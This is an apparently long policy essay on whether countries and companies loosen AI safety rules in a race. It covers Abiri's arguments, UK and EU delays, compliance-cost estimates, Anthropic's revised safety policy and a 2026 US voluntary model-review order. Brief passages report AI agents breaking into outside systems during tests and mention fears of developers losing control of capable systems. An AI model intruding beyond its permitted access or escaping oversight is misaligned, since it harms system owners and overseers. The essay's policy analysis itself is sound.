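Threats, by contrast, change the payoffs. If the country loosening its rules punishes a lone regulator, reducing the payoff from 1 to 0, the threshold rises from two-thirds to four-fifths. A government might then drop a rule even though its expectations haven't changed.

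Real governments can choose how strict to be, watch each other before deciding, and have different amounts at stake. But the game still identifies what matters most, which is how much a country gains by loosening its rules when others don't.

### Does loosening win the race?

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that the gain is small or negative. He calls the policy of giving up safety rules to win an AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice", and finds three assumptions behind it:

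- A burst of unregulated speed produces a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow developers enough to matter in the race.
- Getting to the frontier first adds more to a country's security than hasty development takes away.

The policy makes sense only if all three are true. Abiri disputes each of them, though his argument about the cost of rules relies heavily on evidence from other industries, such as cars and finance.

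Abiri's main evidence on whether a lead in AI can last comes from Stanford's AI Index for 2025. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one, the best American model led the best Chinese model by 9.3% in January 2024, but by only 1.7% in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

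Abiri thinks the lead shrank because AI knowledge spreads easily. Many developers publish their models' weights, researchers change employers, and the cost of running a model at a given level of ability fell 280-fold in about two years. American limits on chip exports also pushed Chinese companies to use their chips more efficiently. DeepSeek reportedly spent about $6 million training a model comparable to one from OpenAI, although he accepts that the full cost of developing it was probably much higher.

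These scores probably exaggerate how far China caught up. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, so two models can score similarly even when one is much better at finding software flaws. Abiri also notes that the gap on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024, but the best models were already close to the maximum score, which left little room for a gap.

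At the end of 2026, the strongest public models are still American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. This fits Abiri's view that leads last months, not decades, but the gap has not closed as his figures might suggest. A follower can copy quickly and still remain behind because the leader keeps improving. A gap of a few months also matters more when models improve fast. Abiri writes that AI capabilities double every six months, so a country six months behind might have models half as capable.

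None of this shows that loosening rules created the American lead. The United States was already ahead while Biden's reporting duty was in force.

Supporters of racing can reply that even a short lead may be valuable. The first country to build a model with strong hacking ability could use it to repair its own software before rivals find the flaws. If AI systems speed up AI research, a small lead might also grow, and the convergence of 2024 would be a poor guide to the future. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice could be rational if a year's lead brought a decisive advantage. He doubts it would, so his case depends largely on the effect on security.

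Abiri argues that loosening AI rules weakens security by removing protections such as labels on synthetic media, tests before release and legal liability. He applies this argument to dangers in each of three periods, which he takes from 2023 Senate testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Over about a year, Abiri worries most about disinformation and cyberattacks. In May 2023, for example, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved stock markets. Over one to three years, he worries that models will help more people make biological weapons. Beyond that, he fears that developers will lose control of systems as capable as humans.

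He also argues that a country can't keep the benefits of a lead if rivals steal its models. This is one of his better points, but one of his examples is wrong. He says the weights of Meta's Llama 3 leaked within days, but Meta published those weights itself, and the article he cites is about the 2023 leak of an earlier model.

Abiri answers three arguments for racing. One is that democracies should reach human-level AI before authoritarian states do, so that democratic values shape its use. He replies that authoritarian states could steal and modify the winner's system. That is a good argument for strict security rules, but a government could impose those while loosening most others.

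Another argument is that safety researchers need the newest models to learn how they fail, so slowing development would slow safety work too. Abiri replies that required tests and gradual releases would give researchers better opportunities to study models. He points to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had paused some genetic research agreed on containment rules that let it resume.

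The third argument is that safety discoveries spread freely, so if one country slows down to make them, its rivals can use them without slowing down. Abiri responds that the Chemical Weapons Convention restrained weapons programmes but still allowed defensive research. But the convention binds all its members, and the biologists at Asilomar also acted jointly. Both cases show that shared restraint can work, but not how a country fares when it restrains itself alone.

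If AI capabilities spread within months, they also spread from countries without safety rules, so a country's own rules can only partly protect it. This is the main weakness in Abiri's case, and he recognises it and calls for international cooperation. His evidence supports the view that countries are in the shared-danger game, in which regulating is best if others will probably do the same. It gives less support to his stronger claim that precautionary rules have few downsides whatever rivals do.

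### Britain: two years without a bill

In November 2023 nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed to let governments test their frontier models before release. A year later Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said he would make these voluntary commitments binding within the next year (Jackson, 2025, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*). Binding commitments would have gone further than the reporting duty Biden imposed.

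In February 2025, unnamed sources in the governing Labour Party told the *Guardian* that ministers were delaying the bill until at least the summer to please the Trump administration. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the parliamentary committee on technology, said her committee had asked the science minister whether the delay was a response to criticism from Vance and Elon Musk. The technology department replied that it still intended to legislate and was refining its proposals to encourage innovation and investment. That month Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

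Ministers postponed the bill again in June 2025, saying they wanted a more comprehensive one. Abiri attributes this to worry that overly prescriptive rules would scare off investment. Prime Minister Keir Starmer left office without introducing it, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress under his successor, Andy Burnham. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, with a second reading scheduled for 13 November 2026. The government did not back it, and such bills rarely become law.

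By the autumn of 2026 AI agents from several companies had broken into outside systems during tests, and UK ministers were talking about safety again. In a speech on 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He proposed amending a cyber security bill already before Parliament so that serious AI incidents and near misses would be identified and reported. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Even the reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack.

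*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. In remarks his office released on 30 November, Burnham warned of "huge risks" from frontier models. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to discuss AI, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026). Two years after Kyle's promise, Britain still has no frontier AI bill.

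American pressure probably contributed to the delay in early 2025. The timing fits, and people inside the governing party anonymously said so. It is a weaker explanation for the full two-year delay, because ministers also wanted a broader bill and disagreed about its contents. The ministers' worry about investment is hard to separate from the American government's stance, since a company that dislikes British rules is more likely to leave if American rules are lighter.

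Washington can also influence other governments more directly, by limiting who can test frontier models. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Narayan announced in October that Britain's institute had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A government that needs American goodwill to test the models has a reason to avoid offending Washington, even if nobody threatens it.

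### The European Union: a delay with several causes

The European Union (EU) passed its main AI law, the AI Act, in 2024. The law's strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed postponing these requirements as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, sets out the original proposal. The final terms come from *Artificial Intelligence* (EEAS), which is an announcement by the EU's member governments, and from *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* (Mondaq).

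| Subject | Commission's proposal | Law adopted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules | Start 6 to 12 months after technical standards or similar tools are ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028 | Start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products |
| Staff training in AI | Governments encourage it; companies have no duty | Companies must support it but need not guarantee a level of knowledge |
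| Systems a company judges not to be high-risk | No registration in the EU database | Registration stays, with simpler forms |
| Marking AI-generated content | Existing systems get until February 2027 | Existing systems get until 2 December 2026 |
| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | No new ban | Ban on AI systems that make them, from December 2026 |

Members of the European Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The text took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started. Lawmakers loosened the act less than the Commission had asked and added a prohibition. They also kept the separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had begun to apply in August 2025 and matter more for catastrophic risk.

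The official explanation is that the technical standards were late. Companies rely on these detailed standards to show that they meet the AI Act's broad requirements. Many countries had also not set up the bodies that would check compliance. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says these problems made the burden "heavier than expected". This is a good reason to delay the high-risk rules, but not to weaken the duty to train staff, which does not depend on the standards. The Commission expected weakening that duty to save companies about €223 million a year, more than the €68 million to €204 million it expected from the delay.

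Worry about competitiveness explains more of the package. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, argued in a 2024 report that excessive regulation was holding European companies back. EU leaders took up his report in October 2024, and in November they called for a "simplification revolution". The Commission later proposed ten packages of simpler rules, covering areas such as farming, chemicals and cars. The effort began before Trump returned to office and extended well beyond AI.

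The United States also put pressure on the EU. In January 2025 Trump called European fines on technology companies "a form of taxation". CCIA's European branch asked for the same fixed dates that lawmakers later adopted, although a fixed timetable also helped European companies plan. But the US government probably would not have wanted the rest of the law. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the law expanded the enforcement powers of the EU's AI Office. The office supervises AI systems built by the same company that developed the underlying general-purpose model, and these companies include the largest American developers.

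Late standards and Europe's own economic worries therefore explain the delay better than American pressure does. Those worries are partly about other countries, since Draghi compared Europe's burdens with those of rival economies. A rival's success can make a government feel pressure to loosen its rules, even if the rival says nothing about regulation.

Critics disagree about how much changed. BEUC, a European consumer group, thinks the proposals went far beyond the "technical" changes the Commission described when it declined to do a separate impact assessment. Raposo (2026), who considers the AI Act too strict, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says the EU has only bought time. The adopted text fits Raposo's description better, because it keeps most of the high-risk rules. But companies now know that lawmakers will move a deadline if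 preparations are late, which gives them less reason to prepare for the next one.

### South Korea and China

A country can bring in binding AI rules while the United States is loosening its own. South Korea's AI Basic Act, for example, took effect on schedule in January 2026. The act requires companies to label AI-generated content and manage the risks of "high-impact" uses, and it sets additional safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

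South Korea's act is only a modest counterexample, however. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, before Trump took office, so legislators did not face his opposition when they voted. The government also promised not to fine companies for at least the first year, and the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. Companies that offer AI services to the public must register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and follow "core socialist values". Competition seems to have softened these rules without preventing them. Abiri explains that regulators dropped a general licensing requirement and an accuracy requirement that companies could not realistically meet from the draft.

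Supporters of loosening often overlook these rules. By January 2025, China already required security assessments, which Biden's order did not. That month David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Biden had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same, and added, "Obviously not." In the shared-danger game, a country can loosen its rules just because it underestimates a rival's willingness to regulate.

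But China's rules are largely about political control. The Communist Party wants to control what chatbots say whether or not other countries regulate theirs, so the rules are weak evidence that China would also hold back its AI industry to prevent a catastrophe. China's example does show that a country can check AI services before release and still stay only months behind the most advanced models.

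### When strict rules spread instead

Strict rules can also spread from one country to another. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, because the EU is the best-known example. A company has to follow a large market's rules to sell there, and if making a separate version for other markets costs more than it saves, the company follows those rules everywhere. For instance, after the EU required phones to use a common charging port, Apple put that port on iPhones worldwide. Other governments may then copy the law, partly because their exporters already comply with it.

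The effect should be strongest for rules about the AI model itself. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to train a separate one for Europe. If European law leads the developer to test its model for dangerous abilities and fix any problems it finds, Americans get the safer model too. Rules about particular uses should spread less, because a company can change a hiring tool's settings or switch off a feature in one region.

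In the two-country game, this raises the payoff for regulating alone, because a country's rules also make foreign models safer. If that payoff rises from 1 to anything above 2, a country in the shared-danger game does best by regulating, no matter what it expects the other to do. This may be one reason the EU has kept its rules for general-purpose models while Britain, with a much smaller market, has yet to introduce any.

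A company can avoid a foreign country's rules by leaving its market. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in May 2023 that his company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Giving up so many customers would be expensive, so a threat to delay a product or leave out a feature is more believable. The Trump administration can also make strict foreign rules harder to keep by threatening retaliation. It has reason to do this even if it never changes American law, because European rules can alter the models that American companies sell at home.

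## Whether looser rules speed up AI and weaken companies' own safeguards

Looser rules might bring AI sooner, and they might also lead companies to build it with less care, but either effect can occur without the other. A company with a new power supply can train models faster and still test them as thoroughly as before, and a company that cuts its testing team may not finish any sooner. According to Abiri, one assumption behind loosening safety rules is that they slow developers enough to matter. The American record since January 2025 offers some evidence on whether they do.

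### What was holding developers back

When Trump took office, frontier developers in the United States faced very few binding safety rules. Executive Order 14110 required reports but gave the government no way to delay a model's release, and California had not yet passed SB 53. Revoking the order can't have sped up development much, because the order was barely slowing it.

The companies were asking for other things. On 8 May 2025, Sam Altman testified to a Senate committee alongside Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the heads of AMD, which designs chips, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), a senator asked what they needed from the government to win the AI race. Smith wanted "more electricians" and broader education in AI, CoreWeave's Michael Intrator wanted it to be easier to build large things, and Altman wanted policy that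 took account of supply chains. In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), Altman wrote that "infrastructure is destiny" and asked for more chips, energy and supercomputers, but named no existing regulation as an obstacle.

These witnesses had reasons to talk about construction, because the hearing was about computing and three of the four companies sell chips or rent out computing power. But if a safety rule had been holding them back, they would probably have said so, since the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, was eager to get rid of such rules. The rules Altman attacked were ones Congress might pass later.

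The administration has done something about each of these limits, with very different prospects of speeding up development.

| What limits development | What the administration did | Probable effect on American developers' speed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Revoked Order 14110 in January 2025 | Small, because the order could not delay a model |
| Permits | Ordered faster permits for data centres in July 2025 | Possibly large, once the new sites open |
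| Capital | Authorised loan guarantees and other support in the same order | Modest, because private investors were already spending heavily |
| Electricity | Proposed in March 2026 to make it easier for data centres to generate their own power | None until the proposal becomes law |
| Chips | Announced in May 2025 that it would rescind a Biden rule limiting exports | Little, because the rule restricted sales abroad |

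Looser rules on chip exports could even reduce America's lead. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that every chip sold to China is one that an American company can't use. When he wrote, the administration was considering letting Chinese companies buy more advanced chips. He cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that this could cut America's advantage in computing power from at least tenfold to about twofold.

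AI has improved very quickly since January 2025, as it did before then. Altman says the price of using OpenAI's models fell about 150-fold between early 2023 and mid-2024, while Biden was president. Some of the later growth also began before the policies that might get credit for it. Construction of OpenAI's giant data centre in Abilene, Texas, was well under way when Altman visited in May 2025, two months before Trump signed the order on permits. Chinese developers also made rapid progress in the same years while subject to binding rules in China.

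Showing that deregulation sped up AI would require finding a model that came out earlier because its developer no longer had to report on it, or a data centre that opened sooner because of a faster permit. Faster permits may well lead to such cases in time, but the revocation of Order 14110 probably won't.

The best argument for a larger effect is that Trump's election made compulsory licences much less likely. If Biden's order had led to them, each new model might have waited months for approval. This is plausible, but Congress had shown little sign of passing a licensing law under Biden either.

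### What a safety law costs a developer

Alexander tried to put a number on the burden. He considered SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball. Under rules like these, the largest companies would publish a safety plan and the document that sets out how their models should behave. They would also protect whistleblowers, test whether a model could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if it could. His estimate has four steps:

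1. Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests, on budgets that he guesses at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a company to do the work itself.
2. He expects training a model of the GPT-6 generation to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion. The testing would add 0.1% to the lower figure.
3. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staffing and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher. That makes 1%.
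4. He allows perhaps another 1% for the next round of rules, which he expects to involve outside audits and checks on where chips are.

If America can train a model ten times larger than China's best, an extra cost of 2% reduces that advantage to about 9.8 times. Alexander also thinks a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years. If equal percentage changes in computing power are worth equal amounts of time, his 2% shortens America's lead by three to six days. If the rules instead add 20%, ten times his estimate, they shorten it by one to two months, which would matter when the best Chinese models are only some months behind.

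The estimate depends heavily on the size of the training run. The same $25 million would be 1% of a $2.5 billion run, or 10% with the tenfold allowance. The last step is also weak. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that checking the location of chips would mean re-engineering how companies sell them and run data centres, which would cost far more than 1%.

Rohit Krishnan, who writes the blog Strange Loop Canon, accepts most of Alexander's facts but not his conclusion. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argues that a company can't isolate its compliance work, because that work slows everyone who has to wait for it. By his count, Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but he thinks it slows the business by much more than that.

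Alexander replied in the comments on Strange Loop Canon that his tenfold allowance already covered this, so Krishnan was counting it twice. Krishnan answered that Alexander was treating friction as a tax, while he himself saw it as a limit on how fast an organisation can move.

The difference matters because a company can pay a tax and still finish on time, but money may not shorten a test that takes three weeks to run. Which of them is right depends on the rule. A licence would create the kind of wait Krishnan has in mind. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly don't, since a company can release a model without official approval and start training the next one while it tests the last, so Alexander's view fits these laws better. Neither man has measured these effects, though. The tenfold figure comes from unnamed people at AI companies, and Krishnan offers no data on how much Facebook's lawyers slow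 it down.

Krishnan also expects safety rules to grow, as he says they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the 11 September 2001 attacks. The state frontier laws partly support him, because the later ones are stricter. But Alexander's second 1% already allowed for outside audits like those in Illinois. The laws would have to grow well beyond that to overturn Alexander's conclusion.

Krishnan also complains that state AI laws reach far beyond testing. He lists Colorado's law on discrimination, Washington's on digital likenesses, California's on training data and Utah's requiring chatbots to identify themselves. Alexander largely agrees. He thinks Colorado's original act would have frightened small businesses and non-profits away from using AI, a loss that can't be measured as a percentage of a training budget. But these are objections to particular rules on the use of AI, and a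 bad law on hiring software doesn't make it more expensive to test a frontier model. Krishnan himself concludes that people should argue about specific regulations instead of being for or against AI safety regulation in general.

Alexander and Krishnan also disagree about whether safety rules might help America's lead. Alexander notes that SB 53 makes companies explain how they protect unreleased model weights, which could make it harder for Chinese spies to steal them. Krishnan replies that companies already guard weights worth billions of dollars and that Chinese progress doesn't seem to depend on theft. If he is right, the law does little to improve security, though complying with it probably costs companies little.

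### The $600 billion estimate

*When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, an essay on the New York State Senate's website, complains that opponents of regulation never say what it would cost, and calls the expense trivial for trillion-dollar companies. But in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the trade group CCIA, calculates that preemption would improve the federal budget by $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

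About $39 billion of this comes from cheaper contracts. Wagener expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade, and CCIA's own research suggests that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive. He assumes that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%. Contractors would then be 3% more productive (20% of 15%), and the government would save 3% of what it spends on these services.

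The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener starts with an estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise economic output by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year. He takes 17.3% of the extra output each year, the share the federal government usually collects in taxes, and adds up the results. This calculation has a serious flaw because it credits preemption with all the growth Penn Wharton expects from AI. The total is right only if state laws would otherwise eliminate all of that growth.

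His assumption about contractors implies a much smaller effect. If preemption raises adoption by 20%, it might add 20% to the tax revenue from AI, or about $112 billion instead of $561 billion. Including the savings from cheaper contracts, the total would be about $150 billion. This estimate still depends on the 20%, for which he gives no evidence.

Other figures also suggest that the estimate is too high. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) gives a "very preliminary" estimate that AI as a whole could reduce deficits by $400 billion over the same decade, two-thirds of what CCIA credits to preemption alone. Wagener himself had put the benefit at no more than $269 billion six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), using different assumptions about growth. Repeating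 his method today would also count some of the gain twice because, as the think tank Third Way notes, the Congressional Budget Office's February 2026 forecast already includes faster productivity growth from AI.

Even a sound version of this estimate would be weak evidence about the effects of frontier safety laws. It covers every state law that singles out AI, and the benefits it counts come from ordinary businesses using AI more. A law that requires OpenAI to publish a safety plan gives an accountant no reason to stop using ChatGPT.

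### Companies change their position

OpenAI's public position on regulation moved a long way between Sam Altman's Senate appearances in May 2023 and May 2025. In 2023 he proposed a new agency "that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. In 2025 he said that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous", Tech Brew (2025) reported. When a senator asked at that hearing whether the government's standards institute should set standards for AI, the other three witnesses said yes, but Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

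He had dropped his support for licences, the strictest kind of precaution anyone was seriously proposing, but he still supported some regulation. He told the senators that there need to be "some guardrails", and Fortune (2025) quotes him asking for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

The change of government is an obvious explanation for Altman's shift since 2023. Thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* suggests that he may have been representing his business and fitting in with the mood. But his business had changed as well. By 2025 more than 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, OpenAI was trying to build $500 billion of infrastructure, and Altman told the committee that American models were not hugely ahead of China's. A licence that delayed each release would have cost the company more than in 2023. Even in 2023 he did not welcome every rule. In the month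 he asked Congress for a licensing agency, he also suggested that OpenAI might leave the EU.

Companies were also trying to influence the government. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America "must win the AI war". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this message back through years of industry lobbying, including an essay against AI safety regulation by the investor Marc Andreessen. If companies helped persuade the government to speed up AI, the government's stance can't fully explain their own.

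### Anthropic's revised safety policy

A published safety policy is better evidence of a company's care than testimony, because outsiders can compare it with what the company does. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy for frontier AI in September 2023. Under the policy, the company had to add stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, and it promised to pause if it couldn't. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI.

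On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that drops the promise to pause. The new version also turns some promised future safeguards, such as security strong enough to keep other governments from stealing its models, into recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic did cite the political climate. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) blamed a combination of three problems:

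- **Unclear evidence of danger.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which was not enough to show that they were dangerous, and a longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous. The company therefore had a weak case for asking others to act.
- **"An anti-regulatory political climate".** Governments had come to prioritise competitiveness and growth, and discussion of safety had made little headway at the federal level.
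- **Safeguards too demanding for one company.** The research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic emphasizes a different reason for the change, "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Williams and Freund mention another motive. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have forced the company to pause.

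These explanations deserve some caution, because a company that weakens a promise has an incentive to blame its circumstances. Most of the problems would have existed under any president. Tests for biological danger would have been just as ambiguous, and Order 14110 never required Anthropic's rivals to match its safeguards. A federal law could have required that, and Washington's stance made such a law less likely, so the political climate probably contributed. But it is hard to argue that it was the main cause.

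The new policy resembles a strategy for the shared-danger game, with companies in place of countries. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong safeguards that it hasn't yet matched. Otherwise it makes no such promise. The old policy began with strict safeguards, which Anthropic could relax if rivals didn't adopt similar ones. The new one begins with weaker safeguards and tightens them if rivals adopt strict ones. Williams and Freund are less troubled than some critics by the loss of the promise to pause, partly because the old policy already allowed exceptions and partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. But they worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also think that a company that blames a lack of coordination should campaign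 harder for regulation.

### Safeguards that companies kept or added

Anthropic strengthened its protections against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, four months after Trump revoked Order 14110. These protections include classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content. The new policy keeps them, and some other companies have added similar filters. Anthropic describes the cost as reasonable, which fits Alexander's view that today's safeguards are affordable. But the company warns that the stricter safeguards future models would need may not be affordable.

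The new policy also commits Anthropic to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, including models used only internally if they pose significant extra risks. The company must also publish a list of safety goals and, in some cases, submit its risk reports to outside reviewers. In April 2026 it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company, request such reviews and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of revisions (2026). The same month it clarified that it could still pause if it thought this appropriate.

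Most of these additions make Anthropic more open about danger without obliging it to stop. It sets its own safety goals and judges its own progress towards them. It could report that a model's risks were unacceptably high and still release the model, although its board and trustees would have to approve the report if its case for release relied heavily on the risks rivals were already creating.

A reader of Krishnan's blog said that leading developers already do almost everything on Alexander's list voluntarily. A law requiring the same things would therefore add little to what they do now, but it would limit what they could later abandon. Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because the promise was voluntary, but it would break California law if it stopped publishing a safety framework.

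## How long a government's wish to accelerate lasts

The harm a government does to safety regulation by trying to speed up AI depends partly on how long it keeps trying. If Washington changes its mind within a few years, Congress can still pass the safety law it has put off. Otherwise, companies may train several more generations of models with only state laws and their own promises to restrain them.

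### The argument that regulation will come anyway

In late 2023, soon after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that societies would regulate AI heavily even without a special campaign for it. He thought recent events had made it unlikely that governments would notice the danger only when it was too late, as many stories about AI catastrophe assume. Biden's order, a British summit on AI safety, a hearing in Congress and public warnings from leading scientists had all come while AI was doing little harm and had barely affected the economy.

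Barnett assumes that people look ahead and often take expert advice, and that they don't need much persuading to care whether AI might kill them. He also assumes that AI will improve gradually and visibly over years, which gives researchers time to show how it can go wrong. If all this is true, public fear will grow along with AI's abilities, and the rules will get stricter. He gave a 60% to 90% chance that before 2035 the United States would require sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models.

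Barnett concluded that advocates should worry less about whether regulation happens and more about whether it is good. His example of a bad law was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which both parties supported. It banned people from bypassing copy protection even when they infringed no copyright, and critics think it discouraged research on cryptography. He therefore preferred AI rules that start modest and tighten as evidence of danger builds up.

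The main objection is that the response may come too late. A dangerous ability could appear suddenly from one model to the next, or in a model that a company uses only internally. Even if progress is gradual, a government that sees the danger can still delay its response, weaken it or aim it at a lesser risk. Barnett's leading piece of evidence, Biden's order, also lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it. But Barnett predicted what governments would do as AI's effects became obvious, and 2026 is a better test of that.

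### What Mythos changed

On 20 March 2026 the White House published its proposal to stop states from regulating AI development. Eighteen days later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding software flaws that the company decided not to release it publicly. Instead, it gave selected companies, including Apple, Google and the security firm CrowdStrike, access through a programme called Project Glasswing. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026) reports that within three days Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in finance leaders to discuss the danger to banks.

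Vance, who had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, was alarmed too. On a call in April, he told the heads of the largest AI companies that models like Mythos could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants because local governments weren't equipped to stop the attacks. Mint's *How Anthropic's mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* attributes this account to people familiar with the call. Bessent gave bank executives a similar warning.

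The officials' stated reason for changing course was concern about hacking, which Anthropic had just shown its model could do, not about AI systems escaping human control. This partly supports Barnett, because officials reacted to a visible ability before it had caused a disaster. It also suggests that officials may not react the same way to dangers that are harder to demonstrate.

Besides Mythos, Tina Nguyen of the Verge credits new rules in other countries and the departure of David Sacks as Trump's adviser on AI, as quoted in The Week's *AI*, a digest of commentary. Sacks left in late March, before Anthropic announced the model. Tech Brew's *The AI laissez-faire era may be over* reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, took over his role and that people saw them as more concerned with security. Mythos might have had less effect on the White House if Sacks had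 stayed, because he thought people were treating it like "some existential threat" when they could use such tools to strengthen their own defences.

In early May the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering a formal government review of new models before release. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, compared it on television to drug approval by the Food and Drug Administration. Wiles wrote the same day that "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy" would drive safe deployment.

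The draft order was much weaker than the comparison suggested. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, describes a leaked text that would have let companies choose whether to give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before launch, and that expressly ruled out using the order to create a compulsory licence. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony after Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg each spoke to him in the hours before. He explained that America was ahead of China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", as Binkley (2026) reported in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*.

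The phone calls probably mattered, given their timing. They also show that Sacks could still influence policy after leaving his job. He remained worried that voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory, even after officials had rewritten the draft to rule that out.

### A review that companies can decline

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to set up a process that works roughly as follows:

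1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on falls into this group.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to protect critical infrastructure.

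A developer can decline to take part at any stage. The government cannot stop a release, whatever it finds, because Trump kept the draft's language against compulsory licences.

The biggest change from the draft was the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that some in the industry had wanted 14 days. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) attributes the cut to warnings from Sacks and industry leaders that a three-month review could slow American companies while China caught up.

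Biden's order compelled companies to hand over test results but gave the government no access to their models. Under Trump's order, officials may get access to a model, which is more useful to a tester than the company's results, but only if the company agrees. Trump's order also covers less, since a model that could help make a biological weapon but is bad at hacking would not be covered.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well the reviews work. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of the process were still confidential. Görgen objects to giving an intelligence agency this job. The FDA publishes its evaluations and people can challenge its decisions in court, while the NSA keeps most of its work secret and has a duty to protect the country, not chatbot users. His objection is strong if the reviews are meant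 to reassure the public, but weaker if they are meant to find software flaws before criminals do, because publishing the test results could help the criminals.

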